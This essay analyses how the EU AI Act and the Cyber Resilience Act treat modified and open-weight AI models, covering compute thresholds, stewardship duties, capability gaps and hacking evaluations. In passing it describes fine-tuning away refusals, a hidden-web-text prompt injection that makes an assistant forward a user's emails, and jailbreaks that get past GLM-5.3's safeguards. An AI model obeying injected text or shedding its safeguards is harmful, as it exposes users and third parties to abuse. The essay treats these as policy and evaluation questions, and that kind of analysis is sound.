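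The Commission chose a proportion because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed limit with much less data than people who modify small ones. By the formula above, if the number of active parameters stays the same, a third of the compute corresponds to a third of the original training data. For the larger Apertus model, this is about 5 trillion tokens and 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The April draft would have set the limit at 3 × 10^21 operations, about 700 times lower.

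The draft also applied a one-third test to the original developer, to decide when an updated model became a new one with its own paperwork. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final test applies only to downstream actors, and that the original provider's later changes create a new model only if it starts another large pre-training run.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. Someone modifying a model like Apertus without a figure for its training compute would reach the limit with about a sixtieth of the compute allowed to someone who had one. Developers of exempt models do not have to give documentation to downstream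 companies, so people who modify those models may be more likely to face this problem. They can work out the number of parameters from the weights, but not how much data the developer used for training.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. It can also use the open-source exemption if it releases the modified model on qualifying terms. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

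According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explained that many European businesses adapt existing models and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and it may revise the criterion.

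The final text also dropped a draft rule for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. Under the draft, the second company would have had to assess the systemic risks if it knew, or should have known, how much compute the original developer had used. Under the final criterion, the second company is probably not a provider, because it used only 22% of the original compute. The original developer has no duty to assess systemic risks either, because its own model is below the threshold. If the original developer had done the further training itself, the full total would apparently count, because the result would still be its own model.

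The criterion is least suited to changes that remove a model's safeguards, because these need very little compute. Retraining Apertus once on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, to stop it refusing harmful requests, would use 5 million tokens, a millionth of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. But in the April draft, the EU AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time had such an effect.

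The Commission's reasoning puts responsibility for small changes on the original developer. It makes people who make large modifications responsible because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how their changes would affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of cheap and common changes. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must therefore consider, before publishing the weights, what happens when people remove the safeguards. If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require either the developer or the person who removes the safeguards to assess the result.

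## The 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act: free editions, donation links and model files

Article 26 of the Cyber Resilience Act required the European Commission to explain how the Act applies to free software. The Commission published a draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) on 3 March 2026, took public comments until 13 April and approved the final text, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July. According to an unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, formal adoption will follow once translations into all EU languages are ready. The guidance is not binding, but the national authorities that enforce the Act are likely to follow it.

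In the Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness Report* (2026), 59% of non-commercial open-source developers said that clear guidance on their status would reassure them about continuing to contribute.

### Who is responsible for a project

The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to free software that is "not under their responsibility", but it does not define responsibility. The Commission's draft guidance assigned responsibility to whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Contributors who control none of these have no duties under the Act, and permission to change the code does not make someone responsible. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the final text, reports the same test.

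This removes GitHub's earlier concern that one employee with commit rights could bring a whole project under the Act. The airline pilot in van Gulik's example is responsible for a project he runs himself, but he has duties only if he also supplies it commercially.

The test is harder to apply when several maintainers share control, because the Commission did not explain how they should divide the responsibility. The test also caused a problem for communities without a legal form, because the draft's flowchart suggested that an organisation could be a steward only if it was responsible for publishing the software. CPANSec, the security group for the Perl language's package archive, asked the Commission to reorder the flowchart's questions so that a community could set up a separate body, such as a cooperative owned by its maintainers, to take on a steward's duties. This request was consistent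 with the Commission's reasoning elsewhere in the draft, which accepted that organisations that only manage a project's brand or collect its donations can be stewards.

### Free and paid editions

Many companies publish a free "community" edition of a program and sell a nearly identical one. The Commission treats the two editions as separate products. The company places the paid edition on the market by selling it, and takes on a manufacturer's duties for it. Because the company does not monetise the free edition, it does not place that edition on the market.

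A company that publishes the free edition is its steward, but an individual who does so has no duties for it, because the Act's definition of a steward covers only legal persons. Orrick reports that the Commission kept this distinction in the final text.

Although the definition also describes a steward as someone "other than a manufacturer", a company can be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, because the Commission applies the definition to each product separately. A company that writes a library for its own products and also publishes it without earning anything from it is the library's steward. This supports the view that Google can be the manufacturer of Chrome and the steward of libwebp.

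The draft was less consistent about whether a company automatically becomes the steward of its free edition. In the passage on community editions, the Commission applied the steward's duties to any company that publishes one. Elsewhere it required that the company give the software sustained support and that the software be intended for commercial activities. The second test follows the Act's definition and should prevail. Under it, a company that publishes a free edition and never works on it again has no duties for it.

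Earning money through a free program can make its supply commercial. The Commission's examples are a free marketplace app that sells goods, a free VPN that sells extra servers, and a fitness app that requires personal data for advertising. But a company that sells an operating system and publishes free libraries for its users is only the steward of those libraries, although they presumably make the operating system more attractive. The difference seems to be whether the sale happens through the free software. So a cloud company that publishes a free video library to attract customers to its paid service, which looked like a manufacturer on the wording of the Act, is more likely to be a steward under the guidance.

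Non-profits got the most favourable treatment in the draft. A non-profit that uses all its earnings after costs for non-profit objectives does not place its free and open-source software on the market, even if it earns money directly from the software. The Commission's example was a browser that earns money from search engines. This supports Hubert's and Bournique's reading of recital 18, and means a non-profit can sell a paid edition and have only a steward's duties.

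The Commission also disregards who financed the work. If a manufacturer pays a developer to add a feature to a free program, and the developer publishes the result for everyone, the developer has not placed the program on the market. Under Recital 18, authorities should disregard how development is financed, but funding from manufacturers should not "in itself" be decisive, which left some doubt about whether company funding could still count as one factor. In the draft, the Commission concluded that it should not contribute to the assessment.

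### Paid support and donation links

Under recital 15 of the Act, charging more than cost for technical support is a sign of commercial activity. The Commission interprets this narrowly, and its test is whether people must pay for access to the software itself, including its maintenance. If anyone can download and install the software for free, the developer can also sell training, consultancy or support without placing the software on the market. A paid edition that comes with technical assistance is on the market, even if a free edition does the same things.

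The limit on prices therefore matters only when a developer bundles support with access to the software. For individuals, the draft counted reasonable living expenses among the costs that the price may cover. Based on the recital's wording, an organisation that gives away a program and sells optional support at a profit might have counted as a manufacturer. Under the guidance it is at most a steward, which matches how the Commission treats optional support for AI models. As with those models, a court could give the recital more weight than the Commission does.

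Donations raised a similar problem, because recital 15 lists donations above cost as another sign of commercial activity. The Commission has nearly eliminated this problem by stating that a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the project's costs. The draft treated reasonable pay for contributors and an individual's living expenses as legitimate uses of the money, which resolves the question Hubert felt unable to answer about developers who live on donations.

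Donations count against the developer when they work like a price. The draft described three situations in which this may happen:

- People must in practice donate to get the software, its essential functions or its updates.
- Donors receive contractual benefits or exclusive advantages that go beyond community perks.
- The way the developer organises donations shows an intention to make a profit systematically, beyond keeping the project going and paying contributors fairly.

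In one of the Commission's examples, a developer publishes the source code but gives ready-to-run files, regular updates and guaranteed security fixes only to donors. The Commission concluded that this software counts as on the market, which is hard to reconcile with its treatment of paid editions. Zhukov's *EU CRA Survival Workshop for Enterprise and Open Source* describes a Dutch company that gives away a Python library and sells business customers a version with security updates. According to the slides, the Act covers the paid version. Under the rule on community editions, the free version would not count as on the market, and the company would have at most a steward's duties for it, even though its users, like the non-donors, don't get the security updates.

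### What changed after the consultation

The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which the Eclipse Foundation hosts, sent the Commission a spreadsheet of comments on the draft, then shared the file for other organisations to reuse (Rico, *CRA Guidance package feedback*, message to members, 2026). The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, gives its account of which of its requests the Commission accepted in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

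The Coalition found the draft's definition of free and open-source software too narrow. The draft required the source code to be public and excluded code that only paying customers or a limited group can see. The final text clarifies that the code may be public either "upstream", in the original project, or "downstream", in a version built from it. Code available only to customers still does not qualify.

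The Commission also made it easier for manufacturers to report flaws in free components to the people who maintain them. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer should use the project's own reporting channel if there is one. The manufacturer need not report a flaw the maintainers already know about, which should spare the maintainers of a popular library from receiving the same warning from hundreds of companies.

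The Coalition asked the Commission not to treat organisations as stewards if they give a project only incidental support, but the Commission did not grant the request. Under recital 19, hosting source code counts as sustained support, so an organisation that does little more than host a project cannot be sure whether it is a steward.

The Eclipse Foundation's concern was different. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, explained that lawmakers had assumed that stewards impose security policies on projects. Many projects write their own, and the foundation only provides coordination and infrastructure. The Commission could not change the duty to have a policy, but in the draft it did match the reporting duties to the kind of support:

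| Support that the steward gives | What it must report |
|---|---|
| Only non-technical help, such as managing the brand or organising events | Nothing, although the Commission encourages voluntary reports |
| Servers and other systems for development | Severe incidents that affect the security of the software |
| Engineers who work on the software | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents on any development systems it provides |

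A steward that provides engineers must also inform users about exploited flaws where appropriate, and must do so directly if it has a direct relationship with them. This is the broader of the two readings of Article 24 and the one Hubert had adopted. The working group added the three levels to a new version of its white paper on stewards, which Rico, in *Update to the Stewards white paper*, credits to Mikael Barbero. The white paper still lists some open questions.

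Foundations have begun to act as stewards. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* explains that the Linux Foundation's legal entities will be the stewards of the projects they host. The Act leaves unclear whether stewards must meet the manufacturers' reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, but this document assumes that they must. According to the steward playbook of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a steward that starts to monetise a program becomes its manufacturer from then on, but not for the versions it published earlier.

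### Whether a file of weights is a product

The Act calls the software and hardware it covers "products with digital elements", and only computer code counts as software. In the draft, the Commission explained that computer code can be machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language.

A bare file of weights fits neither description, because it holds only the numbers that a separate program uses. On this wording, it is probably data rather than software, like a photograph that a program displays.

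The opposing argument is that weights determine how a model behaves, as code does for ordinary programs. The same short program can run many different models, so how a model responds to a request depends mostly on its weights. Files in some programming languages also need a second program, an interpreter, to read them and act on their contents, and the Commission accepts such files as software. A court that focused on the Act's purpose could treat weights likewise, although it would have to stretch the definition.

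Developers usually publish more than the weights, and a release often includes ordinary software for running the model. If a company sells an app that includes the model, the app is a product and the company must consider the weights in its security assessment. The doubt therefore mainly concerns the developer who publishes the weights file.

The Act also applies only to products whose foreseeable use includes a data connection, but this condition would exclude few models. Zhukov's slides cite the Commission's example of a dishwasher that is outside the Act because its built-in software cannot connect to anything. A file of weights cannot connect to anything either, but a developer can easily foresee that people will use it in connected programs.

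The Commission also clarified in the final text that software must run on the user's side to count as a product. Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app people download is a product, while software they only access remotely generally is not. If weights count as software, a downloadable model could therefore fall under the Act, but one used only through a website would not. Remote processing is covered if a product needs it to work, so a company that sells a phone app relying on its own hosted model would probably have to include the model in the app's security assessment.

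The Commission has not addressed the question directly. Its *FAQs on the CRA* ask whether stand-alone software and firmware are products. The draft guidance's passages on source code and open-source software do not mention weights, and neither do Orrick's and Addleshaw Goddard's summaries of the final text.

Officials know that the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions*, reported that the people drafting joint guidance had listed questions about scope and definitions. The European Commission's minutes, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), describe draft answers on security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. The Commission tentatively planned to adopt the answers by the end of 2026.

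In a footnote to the draft guidance, the Commission wrote that computer code "itself does not constitute a product" under the Product Liability Directive. The Directive does treat software as a product, but the Commission relied on a recital that excludes information such as "the mere source code of software". Developers could already argue under the Directive that published weights are mere information, and the footnote strengthens that argument. If courts accepted that weights are data, the developer might escape both the Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, and only companies that build the model into a product would have duties under them.

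### What the source code of a model would be

If weights are software, the developer's duties depend on whether the model is free and open-source software. To qualify under the Act, it must have a free and open-source licence and openly shared source code. At least three things could count as a model's source code.

One candidate for a model's source code is the program that runs the model. This is source code in the ordinary sense, and developers usually publish it, but it reveals little about the model. Another candidate is the training code and data, since training turns them into weights roughly as a compiler turns source code into a finished program. On that reading, DeepSeek's R1 would not be open-source software, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The Swiss model Apertus would have a much better claim to be open source.

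The last candidate is the weights themselves. The Commission requires source code because people cannot practically modify or meaningfully reuse software without it. People can modify a model by training it further, which takes the weights but not the original data. This is a reason to treat the weights as the source code. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence, similarly defines source code as the preferred form for making modifications. But published source code also lets outsiders inspect how a program works, whereas weights are very hard to interpret.

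Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that publishes free and open-source software without monetising it is at most a steward. If its release does not meet the definition of free and open-source software, the company has to rely on the Blue Guide's general test of commercial activity. Regular releases and a business motive suggest commercial activity under that test, so the company could become a manufacturer with full duties for a model that it gives away. The AI Act's exemption requires public weights and does not mention source code, so the same release could be open-source under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

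Under the AI Act, the Commission treats models that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, but under the Cyber Resilience Act it treats variants with different components, configurations or functions as separate products. A developer that offers a free edition and a paid, downloadable one could therefore be the steward of the first and the manufacturer of the second.

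### What a steward of a model would have to do

Suppose that weights count as software and that a company publishes a model under a permissive licence, without charge or compulsory data collection. The company also sells optional access to the same model through an API. It would probably be a steward if it supported the model over time. If it instead moved on to its next model, as developers often do, it might not meet the condition of sustained support and would then have no duties under the Act.

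A steward would have to write a security policy, cooperate with authorities and, depending on its role, report exploited flaws and severe incidents. These duties protect software users from attackers. Under the Act's definition, which OpenSSF quotes, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker used it "without permission of the system owner". A criminal who runs a model on his own computer is the system owner, so his use of the model does not meet the definition, even if it harms other people.

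An incident is severe if it damages the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it can lead to malicious code running in the product or on its users' systems. If someone uses a model to write malware and attacks a hospital with it, the malicious code runs on the hospital's computers, but the hospital is not a user of the model. The table applies these definitions to a steward that has engineers working on the model and hosts the development servers.

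| What happens | Must the steward report it? |
|---|---|
| Attackers use a flaw in the program that loads the weights to take over users' computers | Yes, as an exploited vulnerability |
| An intruder replaces the weights on the steward's server with a copy that contains malicious code | Yes, as a severe incident |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant built on the model forward its user's emails to a stranger | Unclear, because the Commission has not explained whether a model's tendency to follow such text is a vulnerability |
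| A fraudster uses the model on his own computer to write scam messages | No |
| Someone retrains the model to answer harmful requests and publishes the result | No |

The duty to cooperate with authorities is broader, covering "the cybersecurity risks posed by a product". An authority might use it to ask for help with a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The Commission told its expert group in June 2026 that such models had raised significant concerns, and named the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws its response would build on. But a steward faces no fines, and it cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. It could offer the authority its security policy, technical advice and perhaps a safer version for people who choose to install it.

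## Which released models escape duties, and how risky they are

A developer's duties for a free model depend mostly on the licence, on what the developer charges for and on how much compute went into training. The danger depends on what people can do with the weights. To see how well the two match, take five imaginary releases:

- A student retrains a small open-weight model on 40,000 cooking recipes, uploads the result once and charges nothing.
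- A university trains a language model with 10^24 operations, publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence and sells optional support contracts to hospitals at a profit.
- A company trains a much stronger model with 6 × 10^24 operations and publishes it under the MIT licence. It also sells access to the model through an API.
- The same company publishes the same weights, but under a licence that requires any business with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission.
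- A non-profit trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, publishes it under a permissive licence and earns nothing from it.

| Release | Duties under the AI Act | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, if weights count as software | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's retrained model | None, because the change is far too small to make the student a provider | None | Low |
| University model with paid support | Copyright policy and training summary; also technical documentation if a court follows recital 103 | A steward's at most | Low to moderate |
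| Company's strong model, permissive licence | Copyright policy and training summary | A steward's at most | High, above all for hacking |
| The same model with a user-scale clause | Those two, plus technical documentation, information for downstream companies and, for a company outside the EU, a representative | Possibly a manufacturer's | The same as without the clause |
| Non-profit's model above 10^25 | All the systemic-risk duties, or arguably none if the release is not commercial | A steward's at most | Moderate to high, depending on how efficiently the non-profit trained it |

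The company's two releases have identical weights, so a fraudster can do the same things with either. The user-scale clause restricts only very large businesses, so it would stop few criminals. Its one safety benefit is that the company must document its tests and show the results to the AI Office on request, although the Act does not specify which tests to run. Without the clause, the company has the same duties as the university, whose model can do far less harm.

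The student's release is low-risk only because the student started with a weak model. If the student retrained the company's strong model instead, the result would be roughly as capable as the original, and the student would still have no duties.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The risk ratings in the table depend largely on capability. An open-weight model that is years out of date gives criminals little they could not already get, but one that nearly matches the best closed models gives them most of the same abilities without the monitoring.

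Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete.

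More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models' scores on 3 December 2026 with the dates when a closed model had first reached them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only closed models that the public can use, and companies may have had stronger ones in private.

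These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret benchmarks are probably the better guide. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai ranked its open-weight GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written.

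The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

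On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network it matched one released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or long-term planning. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

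By October the leading open-weight model for hacking was Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That puts it six to seven months behind, although some scores come from only a few tests. In a later round of testing, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

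The lag gives defenders a few months to use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. It helps less when attackers learn about a flaw from its fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that the public could read before users received them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

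### What government testers found

Chinese models improved quickly in US evaluations. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. By July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2 matched the overall abilities of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

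In ExploitBench, CAISI's hardest hacking test, a model gets 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and has to build the most powerful attack it can from each. CAISI reports the share of possible milestones the model reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the test, so these scores compare abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

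Moonshot's Kimi K3 then scored 32% on the same test. It also completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, according to a TechInformed report on a joint assessment by the British and American institutes. The evaluators had given it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network. The British institute notes that its networks have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so the result does not show that the model would succeed one time in ten against a well-run company.

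In CAISI's tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and published methods for getting around refusals mostly did not help. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ExploitBench, where nothing in the task looked malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2 has dangerous biology knowledge.

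All of these results are for the model as Z.ai published it. People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so CAISI treats its results as only a lower bound on misuse.

### Two studies of precautions before release

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The retrained model was slightly better than other open-weight models in biology but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

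This is a better test than asking whether a model refuses, because it assumes that attackers will change the model. But its conclusion was soon out of date, since by April 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, above o3's 147. Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models also makes each release look like a small change, even if the changes add up to a large one.

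Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with 4.9 × 10^24 operations. If that is right, the model is below the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and that presumption would not have required OpenAI, or a competitor with the same model, to do the study.

To find precautions that still work after a model is released, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). For some, they first removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

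Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. It also suits biology better than hacking, because learning to program well teaches a model much of what it needs to attack software. Still, a developer with little money could afford filtering, and would pay most of the cost before release, while the developer still controls the model.

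### How well 10^25 picks out capable models

Lawmakers sorted models by risk as well as by commercial activity. An open-source model with systemic risk loses the exemption and takes on duties that suit a dangerous model. But this works only if the classification catches dangerous models, and in practice classification depends mainly on the presumption triggered when training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

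The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability scores, which are rounded to whole points. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
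| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

In this table, the threshold separates closed models from open ones much better than strong models from weak ones. GPT-4 is above the threshold but has the lowest score. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of its compute, and roughly matches Grok 4 with a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. DeepSeek's update matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute.

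These estimates come from outsiders, who cannot see all the compute that counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must include nearly all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, such as compute used for later training and for generating private training data. Some of the open-weight models may therefore be closer to the threshold than they look. But Kimi K2.5 would reach it only if the true figure were over 70% higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

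The counting rules also leave out some important compute. Companies often make efficient models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Suppose a company trains a large model with 6 × 10^25 operations and keeps it private. It then uses 5 × 10^23 operations to generate training data with the large model, and 5 × 10^24 to train a small model on that data. The Commission counts only the data generation and the small model's training, a total of 5.5 × 10^24, which is a little over half the threshold. The small model's abilities still depend partly on the uncounted 6 × 10^25 operations. The exclusion is understandable, since otherwise almost any small model that learned from a large one would pose systemic risk by definition. But it makes compute a worse guide to capability as distillation spreads.

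The same goes for research that makes training more efficient. The Commission does not count failed experiments, or exploratory projects that contribute only knowledge. It also accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.1 × 10^25.

Developers can improve a model considerably without a new large training run. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and credited all of the newer model's gains to further training. By September, CAISI had rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The number of parameters alone does not show whether either version is above the compute threshold. If the base is well below it, further training could add a lot of hacking ability without adding enough compute to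 cross it.

Before the Commission published its guidelines, De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that most open-weight models would lose the exemption if regulators read "open-source" strictly, and that some developers might then stop publishing. De Gregorio added that a loose reading might let very capable models escape scrutiny. The Commission largely chose the loose reading, since it does not require developers to publish their training data or code. De Gregorio also warned that a rigid compute threshold would catch some inefficient or harmless models and miss efficient dangerous ones.

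The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a type of secondary law. But lowering the threshold would not help much. At 4 × 10^24 it would cover DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but also Apertus, the Swiss public model, at about 6.3 × 10^24. The threshold would have to fall again whenever developers became more efficient, and each reduction would cover more universities and small companies.

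### What the power to designate adds

The AI Act relies on the Commission to designate capable models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It has had this power since 2 August 2025. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach.

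This addresses the problem of efficient training, because the Commission can look at what a model does instead of how its developer made it. Open weights make this easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers without Z.ai's help. The Commission and members of the scientific panel could do the same with any model with published weights.

But a designated provider's systemic-risk duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider that expects to cross 10^25 must notify the Commission before training ends. Suppose the company in the earlier example publishes its strong model in June, the scientific panel sends an alert in August and the Commission designates the model in November. By then, people have been downloading the weights for five months. The company must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but it can apply new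 safeguards only to its own hosted version and to later releases.

Designating a model could protect against several later releases, even though it does nothing about the first. Versions from one large training run count as a single model, so a designation of GLM-5.2, for example, would apparently cover GLM-5.3 as well, and Z.ai would have to assess the new version before publishing it.

The standard for designation also moves. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. Open-weight models trail by several months, so most are arguably never among the most advanced, even when their capabilities would have put a closed model in that group half a year earlier. The developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 could use the same argument to ask the Commission to remove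 its classification, which would restore the open-source exemption. But the Commission can also designate a model for equivalent "impact", so it could still designate one that trails in capabilities. A hacking tool that anyone can download may well have more impact than a stronger one that its owner monitors.

Reach is harder to use as a test for open-weight models. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download weights generally do not have to register. Download totals are a poor substitute because one company may download the same file hundreds of times, while another may download it once and serve a million customers.

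### The best case for commerce as a guide to risk

Companies that sell AI can usually pay for precautions. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, and its stock market value was about $65 billion by mid-July 2026. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to finish safety evaluations, eWeek reports. OpenAI had the staff to retrain its own model as an attacker would. A student has no team for this, and a rule that required one would in practice stop the student from publishing.

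Authorities can find sellers, and sellers are in contact with their customers. Sellers also have a reason to advertise their models, make them easy to install and get them into other companies' products, so any fault reaches more people. In 2025 CAISI noted that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. For harm that comes from ordinary mistakes, such as wrong medical information or a biased summary of a job application, the number of users is one of the best predictors of the total damage, and commercial success is a fair guide to that number.

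The strongest open-weight models in the evidence above also come from businesses: Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Amazon. No proof of a sale is needed to show that these companies act commercially when they publish a model. The requirement that a supply be commercial therefore excludes very few of the most dangerous releases, and it spares the AI Office from supervising thousands of hobbyists.

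That argument supports only one of the AI Act's two commercial tests, the one that applies the Act to commercial suppliers. It does not justify easing their duties when they give the model away, because a company that sells API access has the same money and staff whether or not it also publishes the weights.

### The best case against it

Commercial activity is a reasonable guide to how much harm a faulty product causes, but a bad guide to the harm from deliberate misuse, where a single capable user may be enough. A person who downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital needs the file and some hardware, whether or not the developer earned anything.

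A seller also loses most of its advantages once the weights are public. A rich company can't withdraw a copy or see who is using it any better than a non-profit can. The seller is in contact only with its customers, and attackers aren't among them.

Money does not ensure that a company takes precautions either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past Claude models' safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI, which does not sell AI models, had already found that in its own tests GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their own systems.

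The ability to pay for precautions depends more on the training budget than on sales, which weakens the argument from cost. Ten long attempts by GLM-5.2 at the British institute's simulated network would cost about $460, by the institute's figures. Building the network and employing people to interpret the results costs far more, but public institutes already do that. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used under 1% of their compute to filter the training data. A non-profit that can pay for 2 × 10^25 operations can pay for both the test attempts and the filtering, even if it earns nothing from the model.

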